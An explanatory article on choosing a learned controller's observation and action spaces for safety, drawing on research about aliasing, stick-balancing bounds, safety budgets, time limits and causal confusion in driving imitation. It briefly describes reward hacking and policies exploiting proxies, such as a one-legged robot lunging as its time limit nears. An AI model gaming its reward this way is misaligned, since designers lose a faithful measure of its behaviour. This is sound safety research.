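# Choosing what a learned controller observes and which actions it can take, as a means of making it safer

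## What are a controller's observation and action spaces, and why do they bear on safety?

A learned controller is a program that turns observations into actions using a rule it learned in training, either from recorded data or by trial and error. Researchers have trained such programs to load logs with a crane, inspect spacecraft and play video games. Before training starts, the designers have to choose the controller's observation and action spaces. The observation space is the set of inputs the controller can receive, including any memory of past inputs. The action space is the set of outputs it can issue, together with their form, size limits and frequency.

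The choice of observations and actions affects safety because it limits what behaviour training can produce. In the Berkeley policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) trace the main risks of controllers trained by trial and error to how designers initially specify the task. They conclude that some of the safety work has to happen before there is any behaviour to evaluate.

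### The loop

A robot arm at a table has to put cups on a tray. The state is everything about the arm and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the joints, where the cups stand, how full they are, and whether someone is reaching across the table. The sensors turn part of the state into an observation, perhaps a camera image and a list of joint angles. How full a cup is remains part of the state even if no sensor measures it. The policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action, such as "move the gripper two centimetres to the left". The motors carry out the action, which changes the state, and the sensors produce the next observation.

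The usual mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions, i.e. the action space.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
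- R(s, a) is the reward the controller can expect at once for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of observations, i.e. the observation space.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is usually to maximize total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If every observation determines the state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

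Ω is the set of possible readings, and O describes how likely each reading is in each state. A sharper camera may change O while leaving Ω the same. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives the examples of a sensor that is right 80% of the time and one that returns the same reading in both of two states, and so does not help tell them apart.

For a real pair of spaces, written out in full, there is the simulated forestry crane in Kurinov, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation*. The controller receives the positions and velocities of seven driven joints, the position, velocity and orientation of the grapple, the position and orientation of the log, and some task variables such as the distance from the log to its target. It puts out a vector A with one number per joint, which the software converts into target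 positions:

U = clip(q + A · c · dt, u_min, u_max)

Here q is the current position of the joints, c is a scaling factor for each joint, and dt is the time step; "clip" cuts off any target beyond the joint's limits. The researchers kept the increments small because larger ones made the arm erratic and the grapple too unstable to grab the log. Their best controller loaded the log in 94% of attempts. The simulation contained the machine, flat ground and a log. The observation space has no entry for a person, so training could not teach the controller to stop the crane for a bystander.

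### What the spaces leave open

The observation and action spaces don't define the controller's goal, which comes from the reward or from an expert's example and which designers can change separately. Kurinov and colleagues, for example, tried four ways of staging the same three reward terms (approach the log, lift it, lower it gently) without changing either space. The training algorithm is another separate choice. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) treat the action space as part of the environment, so they expected their findings to apply across algorithms, except for continuous actions such as an exact steering angle. Their results in a simple navigation task support that exception, since continuous control was the slowest to learn with one software library but not with another. These choices are therefore separate by definition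 but interact in practice. *Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) likewise describes learning algorithms as sensitive to the observation space, the action space and the reward.

Two training methods are common in this field. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives reward, and the algorithm adjusts it towards whatever brought more reward. This is attractive because nobody has to specify good behaviour in advance, but the reward is an imperfect proxy for what the designers want, so a policy can score well on it while behaving badly (reward hacking). Behavioural cloning uses no reward. It trains the policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions from the recorded observations, much as one would train a program to label photographs. However, the expert may have used information that the recording lacks. For example, if a crane operator stopped because someone shouted,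 a recording without sound would not show why.

Both methods suffer from distribution shift, in which the situations a policy encounters in use differ from those in its training data. A policy trained in a simulator encounters this shift as soon as it runs in a real workshop. A cloned policy can also cause the shift itself, because one small error moves the arm somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings offer little guidance. Distribution shift makes a learned policy's choices hard to trust, but it does not add to the actions the policy can choose from. A limit on the action space therefore still holds for inputs that nobody anticipated during training, whereas even a well-designed reward does not guarantee how the policy will act on them.

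### Counting policies

Suppose the arm's sensors can give four readings: the table is empty; there is a cup; there is a cup with a hand beside it; the gripper already holds a cup. The arm can hold still, move slowly or move fast. A deterministic policy without memory always gives the same action for the same observation, so it is a table with four rows and one action in each. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes such policies as one free choice of action per observation. Three choices in each of four rows make 3⁴ = 81 policies. In general, there are |A| to the power |Ω| policies, where A is the set of actions and Ω is the set of observations.

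Removing "move fast" leaves 2⁴ = 16 policies. None of them moves fast next to a hand, so no reward, data set or bug in the training code can produce a policy that does.

Suppose the designers keep all three actions but remove the hand detector, so that "cup" and "cup with a hand beside it" become a single reading. Then 3³ = 27 policies remain. The 54 lost policies are all those that treat the two situations differently, including the one the designers would most like, which reaches for the cup when it stands alone and holds still when a hand is beside it. Any remaining policy that holds still near a hand also never reaches for a cup.

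Both changes shrink the set of policies, but only removing the fast action eliminates those that move fast near a hand. These make up a third of the original set (27 of 81) and still a third after the merger (9 of 27). Whether a smaller set is safer therefore depends on which policies are removed. Even without the fast action, eight of the remaining 16 policies move slowly when a hand is near, which is still unsafe if a slow gripper can break a finger.

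Real controllers mostly have continuous readings, and many choose partly at random, so nobody can list all their possible policies. The observation and action spaces still limit what those policies can be. A random policy cannot give any probability to an action that does not exist, and it must choose actions with the same probabilities in two states that produce the same observation (known as aliasing). Training therefore cannot produce a behaviour outside the set of possible policies, whether that behaviour is harmful or badly needed. Which policy it produces from within the set depends on the reward, the data and the algorithm. The limit applies to commands, not to their consequences, so a series of slow moves may end where one fast move would have.

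### Memory and timing

The count above assumed that the arm reacts only to the present reading. If it also remembers the previous one, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible inputs and 3¹⁶ policies, a little over 43 million. So memory widens the observation space without adding a sensor. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) note in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that a policy with finite memory can be rewritten as a memoryless policy over an enlarged state. For example, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) cites an Atari game-player as a success for memoryless policies, but each of its observations consisted of the last four screen frames.

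A small problem that Spaan works through shows how much a controller can gain from memory. Two states look identical to the controller. One action moves the system out of the first state, and the other moves it out of the second. Changing state gives a reward of r, and failing to change gives −r. With r = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a controller that could tell the states apart would collect a total discounted reward of 10. A controller with no memory and no randomness can only repeat the same action, so at best it changes state once, then gets stuck and ends with a total of −8. Choosing an action by coin toss at each step averages 0. A controller that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and collect at least 8.

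Memory can also let a controller infer information that its designers never supplied. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look the same. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and its moves succeed nine times in ten. After two moves east without reaching the goal, the probability that it is in the rightmost cell has risen from a third to about 74%, even though it has no position sensor. A designer who left out position on purpose may therefore not have kept it from the controller.

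The size and frequency of actions belong to the action space for a similar reason. An arm that can move two centimetres per command, ten times a second, has a top speed of 20 centimetres a second. With the same list of actions at fifty commands a second, it can reach a metre a second. Designers sometimes deliberately reduce how often a controller chooses an action. In experiments with the shooting game Doom, Kanervisto and colleagues held each chosen action for four frames. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) lists control frequency and the action space among the design decisions that earlier work on walking robots found to significantly influence training. A cap on how strongly, how fast or how often a controller may act is an authority limit. The scaling factor c in the crane's formula is one such limit, provided the raw output is itself bounded.

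### Four possible changes

A designer who is unhappy with a controller can add or remove an observation, or add or remove an action.

Adding an observation lets a controller distinguish situations that used to look alike. Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a tutoring program that records only whether a student solved a problem. Two students with the same answers may need different next exercises if one of them is frustrated, and a webcam could tell them apart. The paper's algorithm looks for observations worth splitting in this way and proposes them to the designer. Keramati and Brunskill tested the algorithm on simulated tasks with a simulated designer, and the webcam is a hypothetical example.

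Removing an observation can help too. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) reports on 110 controllers trained for space control tasks, such as flying around another spacecraft to inspect it. A sensor that counted the points already inspected hindered learning and led to worse policies, even though such a count seems useful. The drawback of observing less is clearer in an example from Gilbert and colleagues. A car that keeps a standard distance from other road users is far easier to train than one that follows pedestrians' eye movements to predict who will step into the road, but it approximates safe driving more crudely.

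The best evidence about restricting actions comes from games. Competitors who trained agents for Minecraft often removed "sneak", which the task did not need, and "backward", because an untrained agent otherwise spends its time jittering back and forth. Kanervisto and colleagues confirmed part of this in Obstacle Tower, a game of climbing through random levels, where every agent that could move backward learned more slowly. In the harder Doom scenarios, however, agents with more buttons did better. They advise starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent begins to learn. A designer can also use action masking, which forbids an action only in the states where it is unsafe.

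All of these experiments measured how well or how fast a controller learned its task, and none measured harm. Showing that a controller learns better with fewer actions doesn't show that it is safer, which needs separate evidence. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a policy confined to a few control variables can both learn faster and carry less risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. The counting argument makes the lower risk plausible when the missing actions are the harmful ones.

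### The same choice in classical control

Control engineers faced this question long before anyone trained a policy. When they design a control system for a chemical plant or an aircraft, they decide what to measure and what to manipulate before they write the control law, the formula that turns measurements into commands. This first step is called input/output selection. In *A review of methods for input/output selection*, van de Wal and de Jager (2001) define it as choosing the number, place and type of actuators and sensors, and point out that the choice affects the system's performance, complexity and cost. They also stress that the problem is combinatorial. Ten candidate sensors and five candidate actuators, with at least one of each selected, give 1,023 × 31 = 31,713 combinations, too many to settle by intuition.

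Two concepts from that tradition, observability and controllability, carry over. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its measurements over a stretch of time and the commands it received. A cart on a rail with only a position sensor is observable, because its speed can be calculated from successive positions. A system is controllable if some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other in finite time. If a second cart on the same rail has no motor and no link to the first, the two carts together are uncontrollable.

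Engineers normally want both properties because they worry about a controller that can do too little, but a controller that can do too much may be unsafe. If the commands can move the arm to any state, they can move it to one where the gripper closes on a hand, so a designer may prefer to give up some controllability to rule that out. Engineers can inspect the formula of a hand-written control law for such cases. A learned policy is usually much harder to read, and the observation and action spaces are among the few parts of its design that a person still writes down explicitly.

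Observability is a limited guide to safety because it treats every part of the state alike. A robot arm fails the test if its sensors never reveal the exact weight of the tray, just as it does if they never reveal a person's hand, though missing the hand is usually more dangerous.

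## What must a controller observe to act safely?

A controller needs to observe anything that changes which action is safe. When two states call for different actions but produce the same observation, a policy that reacts only to that observation will sometimes act wrongly in at least one of them. Real sensors often fail to distinguish such states. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a parked vehicle that hides a pedestrian from a car's camera. Even when the observations do determine the state, the signal may be too faint or arrive too late for the controller to keep an unstable system under control.

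### What aliasing costs

Take the robot arm that picks up cups, without its hand detector. The reading "cup" now covers two states, one in which the arm should reach and one in which it should hold still. Suppose that picking up a cup earns 1, striking a hand costs C, holding still earns 0, and a hand is present in one reading out of a hundred. A policy that reaches with probability x then earns on average

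x · (0.99 − 0.01 · C)

per reading. This is a straight line in x, so choosing at random never beats the better of the two fixed choices. If C is below 99, the best policy always reaches and strikes a hand once in a hundred readings. If C is above 99, the best policy never picks up a cup. With the detector, the best policy reaches when there is no hand and holds still when there is one, for any C above zero. The missing observation therefore makes safety depend on whether the designers set the penalty high enough, and if they did, the arm is useless.

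A controller that cannot observe a hazard can only be cautious everywhere. Safeguards that correct or block an action just before it takes effect are little help, because they generally need the obstacle's position or a model of it. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead adds a safety term to the training reward, so that a policy that observes only its own state and the goal still keeps its distance from obstacles. This margin can only reflect the obstacles present in training, so if someone later puts a crate on the route, the policy receives the same observations and takes the same route.

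In a longer task, being unable to tell just two states apart can lose a controller an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), using a problem that Spaan also works through, in which two states look identical but each requires a different action to leave. If leaving gives a reward of R, failing to leave gives −R, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, a controller that can tell the states apart receives 2γR/(1 − γ) more than the best deterministic policy without memory. This gap grows without limit as R increases, so designers can't assume that performance will decline only gradually as a few states become indistinguishable.

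Choosing between the actions by coin toss at each step works better than repeating one action in this problem because it gets the controller unstuck, a benefit that didn't apply to the arm, which wasn't stuck. But the controller then takes the wrong action half the time, so this is a poor remedy if one wrong action can injure someone.

Aliasing also distorts what the controller learns about consequences. Temporal-difference learning, a common training method, estimates the value of a situation from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the controller's next observation. Singh and colleagues describe two readings that both lead to the same third reading. A reward of 2 always follows a step later after one of them but not the other. Because the third reading is the same in both cases, the simplest version of the method gives the first two the same value. If the delayed outcome were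 a collision instead of a reward, the method would rate the dangerous reading and the safe one as equally good.

### What memory can repair

Remembering the last action is enough to solve the two-state problem, because that action reveals which state the system is now in. Designers usually supply such memory either by giving the policy a window of recent observations and actions, or by having a separate program maintain a belief (a probability for every possible state) and pass it to the policy.

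Memory can help a controller distinguish two situations that currently look the same, but only if its earlier observations differed between them. If a car's camera filmed a pedestrian walking behind a van, a policy with memory can slow down. If the pedestrian was already behind the van when the car arrived, the earlier images don't show the pedestrian, so the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. A longer history can also mislead a policy trained by behavioural cloning.

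Finding the best policy for a given set of observations can be hard. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general for policies without memory, so no known efficient method handles every case. A simulator can make the search easier. Van Zuijlen and Antunes describe a training method that uses the simulator's full state to estimate how likely each hidden state is given an observation and how good each action would be in that state. The finished policy still receives only the observation, so training with the full state can help find a good policy for the real machine's sensors but cannot make that policy distinguish states that produce the same observation.

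### A limit that holds for every controller

Some observation spaces make control fragile however much memory the controller has. The standard illustration is balancing a stick on the palm, which Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model as a pendulum standing on a moving cart. Let x be the position of the hand, θ the tilt of the stick and g the acceleration due to gravity. For small tilts of a stick of length L, with its mass treated as a point at the top,

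ẍ + L · θ̈ = g · θ,

where two dots mark an acceleration.

If the hand stays still, ẍ is zero and the tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt), with p = √(g/L). This growth rate is the system's unstable pole, as long as the stick is too light to move the hand. For a one-metre stick, p is about 3.1 per second, so a small tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds, and a shorter stick falls faster.

If the controller observes only the sideways position of one point on the stick, at height h, its reading is x + hθ. The stick can pivot about this point, with the hand moving one way and the top the other, so that x = −hθ and the reading stays at zero. Substituting this into the equation gives (L − h) · θ̈ = g · θ, so the tilt grows at the rate q = √(g/(L − h)). This rate, at which the stick can topple without changing the reading, is the unstable zero. If the controller observes the top of the stick, there is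 no such motion. The lower the observed point, the closer q is to p, and the harder it is to detect the stick's natural fall.

The bound concerns sensor error. Let P(s) describe how the watched point responds to the force on the hand, and C(s) how the controller turns readings into force, for signals that vary as e^(st). The feedback loop multiplies a sensor error by

T(s) = P(s)C(s) / (1 + P(s)C(s))

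before it appears, with its sign reversed, as movement of the watched point. Steady oscillations correspond to imaginary values of s, and the largest size of T over all of them is the worst-case amplification. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At s = p the response P is infinite, so T(p) = 1, whatever the controller.
2. At s = q the response P is zero, so T(q) = 0.
3. If the controller keeps the stick up, T has no infinities where s has a positive real part. By the maximum modulus theorem from complex analysis, T cannot then be larger anywhere in that region than it is for some steady oscillation.
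4. Multiply T by (s + q)/(s − q). This factor has size 1 for every steady oscillation, so it leaves the worst case unchanged, and its infinity at s = q cancels against the zero of T.
5. At s = p the product has size (q + p)/(q − p), so the worst-case amplification is at least that large.

The bound equals (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r = √(1 − h/L), so it depends only on how far up the stick the watched point is. It is about 1.9 at h = 0.9L, 3.4 at 0.7L, 5.8 at 0.5L and 38 at 0.1L. When the watched point is a tenth of the way up, an oscillating error of 3 millimetres at the worst frequency moves that point by at least 11 centimetres.

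C(s) can be any linear controller, with any amount of memory. Xu and colleagues point to similar bounds for nonlinear controllers that change over time, and argue that the limit also applies to learned controllers because a nearly upright stick behaves almost linearly. The system is observable at every height above zero, so it passes classical control's yes-or-no test for observability even at 0.1L, where the stick is close to impossible to balance.

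Delay makes the bound worse, multiplying it by e^(pτ), where τ is the time between measurement and action. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle take as typical of people, this factor is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre one. For a one-metre stick watched at its midpoint, the factors for delay and sensor position multiply to about 15. Anyone can check the direction of these effects with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of the top. Balancing a long stick while watching a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while watching its tip, so the sensor's position can matter more than the instability of what it measures.

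### Learned controllers on the same task

Xu and colleagues tested whether learned controllers run into this limit. They simulated a camera watching a one-metre pole on a cart, and made the pole invisible above 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres. The controller received either the exact position of the highest visible point or a neural network's estimate of it from depth images (typical error 0.03% of the range) or colour images (0.25%).

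Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of controller. One was a reinforcement learning (RL) policy that received the last 200 readings, covering four seconds, and earned a point for each step before it failed. The other was a robust controller, which they built by fitting a linear model to recorded data and then computing the feedback rule with the smallest worst-case error. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed up for ten seconds, with the tilt under 15 degrees and the cart within 0.6 metres of the centre. The table gives their success rates beside the bound for a light pole.

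| Height (m) | Bound | Exact, RL | Exact, robust | Depth, RL | Depth, robust | Colour, RL | Colour, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 76% | 100% | 66% | 58% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 100% | 57% | 99% | 41% | 1% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 100% | 26% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results follow the order the theory predicts. Both kinds of controller did worse at lower heights, where sensor error also did more damage. Switching the learned policy from exact readings to depth images made no difference at 1.0 metres but reduced its performance by 31 percentage points at 0.8 metres. With colour images, hiding the top ten centimetres reduced its performance from 58% to 1%.

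The bound does not explain every result in the table. With exact readings there is no sensor error to amplify, yet the learned policy succeeded every time at 0.8 metres and failed every time at 0.7, where it lasted 1.8 seconds on average. The task was probably still feasible at 0.7 metres. In a separate test at that height, Xu and colleagues ran a robust controller, built from recordings of the full state, using only the position of the visible point. Starting with the cart centred and still, it recovered from tilts of up to 6.5 degrees, while the starting tilts in the main trials never exceeded 2.9 degrees. The observations therefore seem to have been good enough for control but not for training. The researchers suspect that when control is this delicate, only nearly perfect policies last long enough to earn a useful reward, so trial and error has little to build on.

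Later theoretical work supports part of this. Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by estimating its gradient, the direction of change that would most improve performance. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) proved in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* that, for linear systems, these estimates become arbitrarily noisy as an unstable part of the system becomes harder to influence. They also derived a similar result for partially observed systems. In the worst case, the noise grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

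*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds for any learning algorithm. For linear systems with random noise and partial observations, it establishes a minimum amount by which a controller learned from a fixed set of recordings must fall short of the best one. This shortfall is large when small errors about certain features of the system greatly worsen control and the recordings contain little information about those features. The limit still applies if the policy is given a longer history. A better-placed sensor can therefore greatly reduce the training data needed, and Lee and colleagues recommend designing the system and the learning together.

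A controller needs the most accurate measurements of the parts of a system where deviations grow if it ignores them, because errors in parts that settle by themselves fade. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) presents a learning method that estimates only the unstable part of a system, which may be much smaller than the full state. Adding sensors also doesn't make up for noisy measurements. In an experiment in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), a controller with all 64 sensors, enough to observe the full state, learned to stabilise a simulated system when measurement noise was at most 5%, but noise of 10% or more severely disrupted its training.

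### Estimating the state instead of measuring it

When a controller can't measure the whole state, engineers often add a filter that estimates the rest, then treat the estimate as a measurement. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, this design is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, and it is optimal if the model is exactly right. The version that measures the full state, the linear-quadratic regulator, has a guaranteed safety margin. It keeps the system stable even if the motor is half as strong as the designers assumed, or any amount stronger. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the design with the filter has no guaranteed margin.

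His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, of which the controller measures one, with noise. Let m be the true strength of the motor divided by the assumed strength. The filter predicts the state using the assumed strength, so if m is not 1, its estimate is wrong in a way that depends on the controller's own commands. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d · f), where f = 2 + √(4 + Q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

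Q is how heavily the design penalises deviations, and σ is the strength of the noise disturbing the system. With Q = σ = 1, the product of d and f is about 18, so a motor 6% too strong makes the system unstable. Larger values of Q and σ can bring the upper limit on m arbitrarily close to 1, and a similar condition gives a lower limit that can also be brought arbitrarily close to 1. For Q = σ = 1, the undated note *doyle counterexample* gives the stable range of m as 0.92 to 1.06 when the state is estimated, and as anything above 0.47 when the state is measured.

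Unlike the stick-balancing bound, this result concerns one way of designing a controller. The same note reports that a simple industrial controller (a PID controller, which responds to the present error, its running total and its rate of change) tolerated any m above 0.33 on Doyle's system. The observation space therefore allowed a robust controller, but the optimal design method did not produce one. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Venkataraman and Seiler in which learning by standard gradient descent on Doyle's system also produced controllers with poor margins. If the simulated motor always has the strength that the policy trained with, good performance in the simulator is therefore no evidence that the policy tolerates other strengths.

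### Adding a safety budget

A controller sometimes needs to know a running total that no sensor measures. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut past people. Each use adds 4 units of risk, and the designers allow a total of 10 per shift. This limit creates a case of aliasing, because the sensors give the same readings at the start of the shortcut whether the robot has already taken it twice or not at all, but a third use would exceed the limit.

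Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, repair this by giving the policy its remaining budget z as an extra input. The budget starts at the allowed total d, and after each step the software updates it:

z_next = (z − cost) / γ, with z = d at the start.

Without discounting (γ = 1), two shortcuts take the robot's budget from 10 to 6 to 2, and a third would take it to −2. If later costs count for less (γ < 1), dividing the remaining budget by γ after each step expresses it at its current value. With γ = 0.9, three shortcuts in a row would take the budget from 10 to about 6.7, then 3.0, then −1.2.

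The method also changes the training objective, which is the ordinary task cost while z is at least zero and a large penalty at every step once z is negative. Safety costs are never negative, so without discounting, a policy that exceeds the budget cannot get back within it. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost keeps within the budget with probability one. Limiting the average is a much weaker requirement, because a policy can average 10 by incurring a safety cost of 20 on half of its runs and zero on the others. In Sootla and colleagues' tests on balancing a simulated double pendulum, two standard methods kept to the limit on average but exceeded it on some runs.

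They also tested the effect of removing each change. Without the penalty, the policy behaved much like one trained with no safety limit, so the extra observation does little unless the objective includes a penalty. Without the budget input, the double-pendulum policy became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing its task considerably worse. The budget input therefore improved performance partly by letting the policy incur more of the permitted harm, and designers who add one should expect the controller to use the budget they set.

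In a simpler pendulum task, removing the budget input made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the budgets were similar across runs at any given moment. A designer who tested only on this task might conclude that the input was unnecessary.

The guarantee does not fully hold for a trained policy. In practice the penalty is finite, and a few runs exceeded the budget in more complex navigation tasks. Very large penalties produced more violations, probably for numerical reasons. The method also does not prevent violations during training. It depends on the cost signal, so if nothing on the robot registers a near miss, the budget does not fall.

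In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) allow only actions after which the lowest achievable future cost still fits within the budget. Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs is enough when outcomes are certain, but can leave the controller with no permitted action when they are random. Suppose the budget is 2, and an action leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one where a cost of 4 is unavoidable. The expected cost is 2, so the action is allowed, but half the time the controller then faces a cost of 4 with a budget of only 2. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the approach to tasks with no end, where a fixed total budget would eventually run out.

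### Adding the remaining time

A deadline causes aliasing in the same way, because two moments can look identical even though one is much nearer the end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a controller that can either stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but a controller that can't observe the time remaining does best by never jumping. Adding the time remaining to the controller's observations also significantly improved performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks.

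However, observing the clock can also make a controller less safe. In another of their tasks, a car has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80%, but carries a 10% risk of collision. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and that in the remaining 10% of cases overtaking leaves it where it was. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time, against 50% for waiting. A policy that observes the clock can therefore learn to wait at first and overtake on the last step. The reward treats a collision as no worse than running out of time, so overtaking then is correct by that measure, though it would be a bad choice on a real road.

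Similarly, a simulated one-legged robot trained by Pardo and colleagues threw itself forward to gain distance as its time ran out, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. This is good performance if the task really ends at the deadline. If the time limit is only a convenience of training, Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving the clock out of the policy's observations and changing the learning rule to count the reward the policy could expect to earn after the limit cuts off a run. A hopping robot trained this way on runs of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

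## Why can a learned controller do better when it observes less?

A learned controller can do better when it observes less because an extra observation may offer an easy way to fit the training data that fails once the policy is in control. The extra observation cannot make the best possible policy worse, since that policy could ignore it, but training seldom finds that policy. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on a variable that correlates with the right action but does not cause it. In several experiments, controllers drove, played games or grasped objects better after their designers removed such a variable.

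### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. Two policies learn to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives a camera image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so in the recordings the light is a very reliable sign that the driver is braking, and it is easier to detect than a pedestrian. The first policy therefore learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy itself brakes, so a policy that waits for the light does not stop for pedestrians. The second policy cannot see the light, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

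A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, shows where the misleading pattern comes from. Arrows run from the previous observation and the previous action to every variable in the present observation. Some of those variables, including the pedestrian but not the brake light, have arrows to the expert's present action. The brake light is still correlated with that action because the two share a past cause, which statisticians call a confounder. If a pedestrian stepped into the road a moment ago, the driver braked, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver brakes now too.

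Once the policy takes over, its own previous action controls the light, so the light no longer indicates what a good driver did a moment ago. The link between the pedestrian and the right action does not change. An experimenter could test whether the light causes braking by switching it on by hand and watching whether the human driver brakes. Under mild assumptions, de Haan and colleagues prove that a policy can predict the expert's response to every such intervention only if it uses the correct causal graph.

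Designers usually test a cloned policy on held-out data, meaning recordings kept out of training, but this does not reveal the problem. Suppose the driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames on average. A policy that repeats the previous action, which it reads off the light, matches the driver in 98% of frames. Suppose another policy looks for pedestrians but sometimes misses one, and matches the driver in 95%. Training selects the first policy, which also scores higher on the held-out data because the human driver operates the light in those recordings too. When the first policy controls the car, its own actions operate the light, so it starts off without braking and never brakes.

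### Adding the previous action

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, where a robot hops, the action became one more number in the input. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies had the same network design and demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the action, or the original image without the symbol.

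All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The scores of policies that didn't observe the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that did observe it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that observed the previous action predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse.

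The researchers added these inputs on purpose, but a record of the car's recent movements, a natural input for a driving policy, has a similar effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, with and without the path the car had just taken. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts held-out driving, so lower is better.

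| Observations | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy that observed the past path predicted human driving better but had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but this policy did worse on all three measures of actual driving. Unlike most experiments on observation spaces, this one counted a harm, in this case collisions.

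Without history, however, the policy has no information about hazards that have gone out of view, such as the pedestrian behind the van. Keeping the earlier images that show such a hazard also gives the policy information about how the car has been moving.

Letting a policy practise does not always remove the problem. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) tested GAIL, a method in which the policy acts in a simulator and earns reward when a second network cannot tell its behaviour from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL's average return fell from 3,506 to 579 when the previous action was added to the observation. They then had the controller simulate several candidate actions before each step and take the most promising. This raised the return to 1,717 with the previous action still included, though results varied widely between runs. The same planner achieved 3,633 without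 the previous action.

### The car that stays stopped

Sometimes designers cannot delete the misleading variable because the policy needs it. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) trained policies in a driving simulator on a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". Without the speed, a policy that works from a single image cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. But in the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary the next moment, for instance at a red light. The policies therefore learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and then had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

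The share of runs that failed because the car stood still rose as policies were trained on more driving data, from 2 hours to 10, 50 and 100. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. Most of the additional hours showed the same few common behaviours, so they strengthened the misleading pattern more than they added rare situations.

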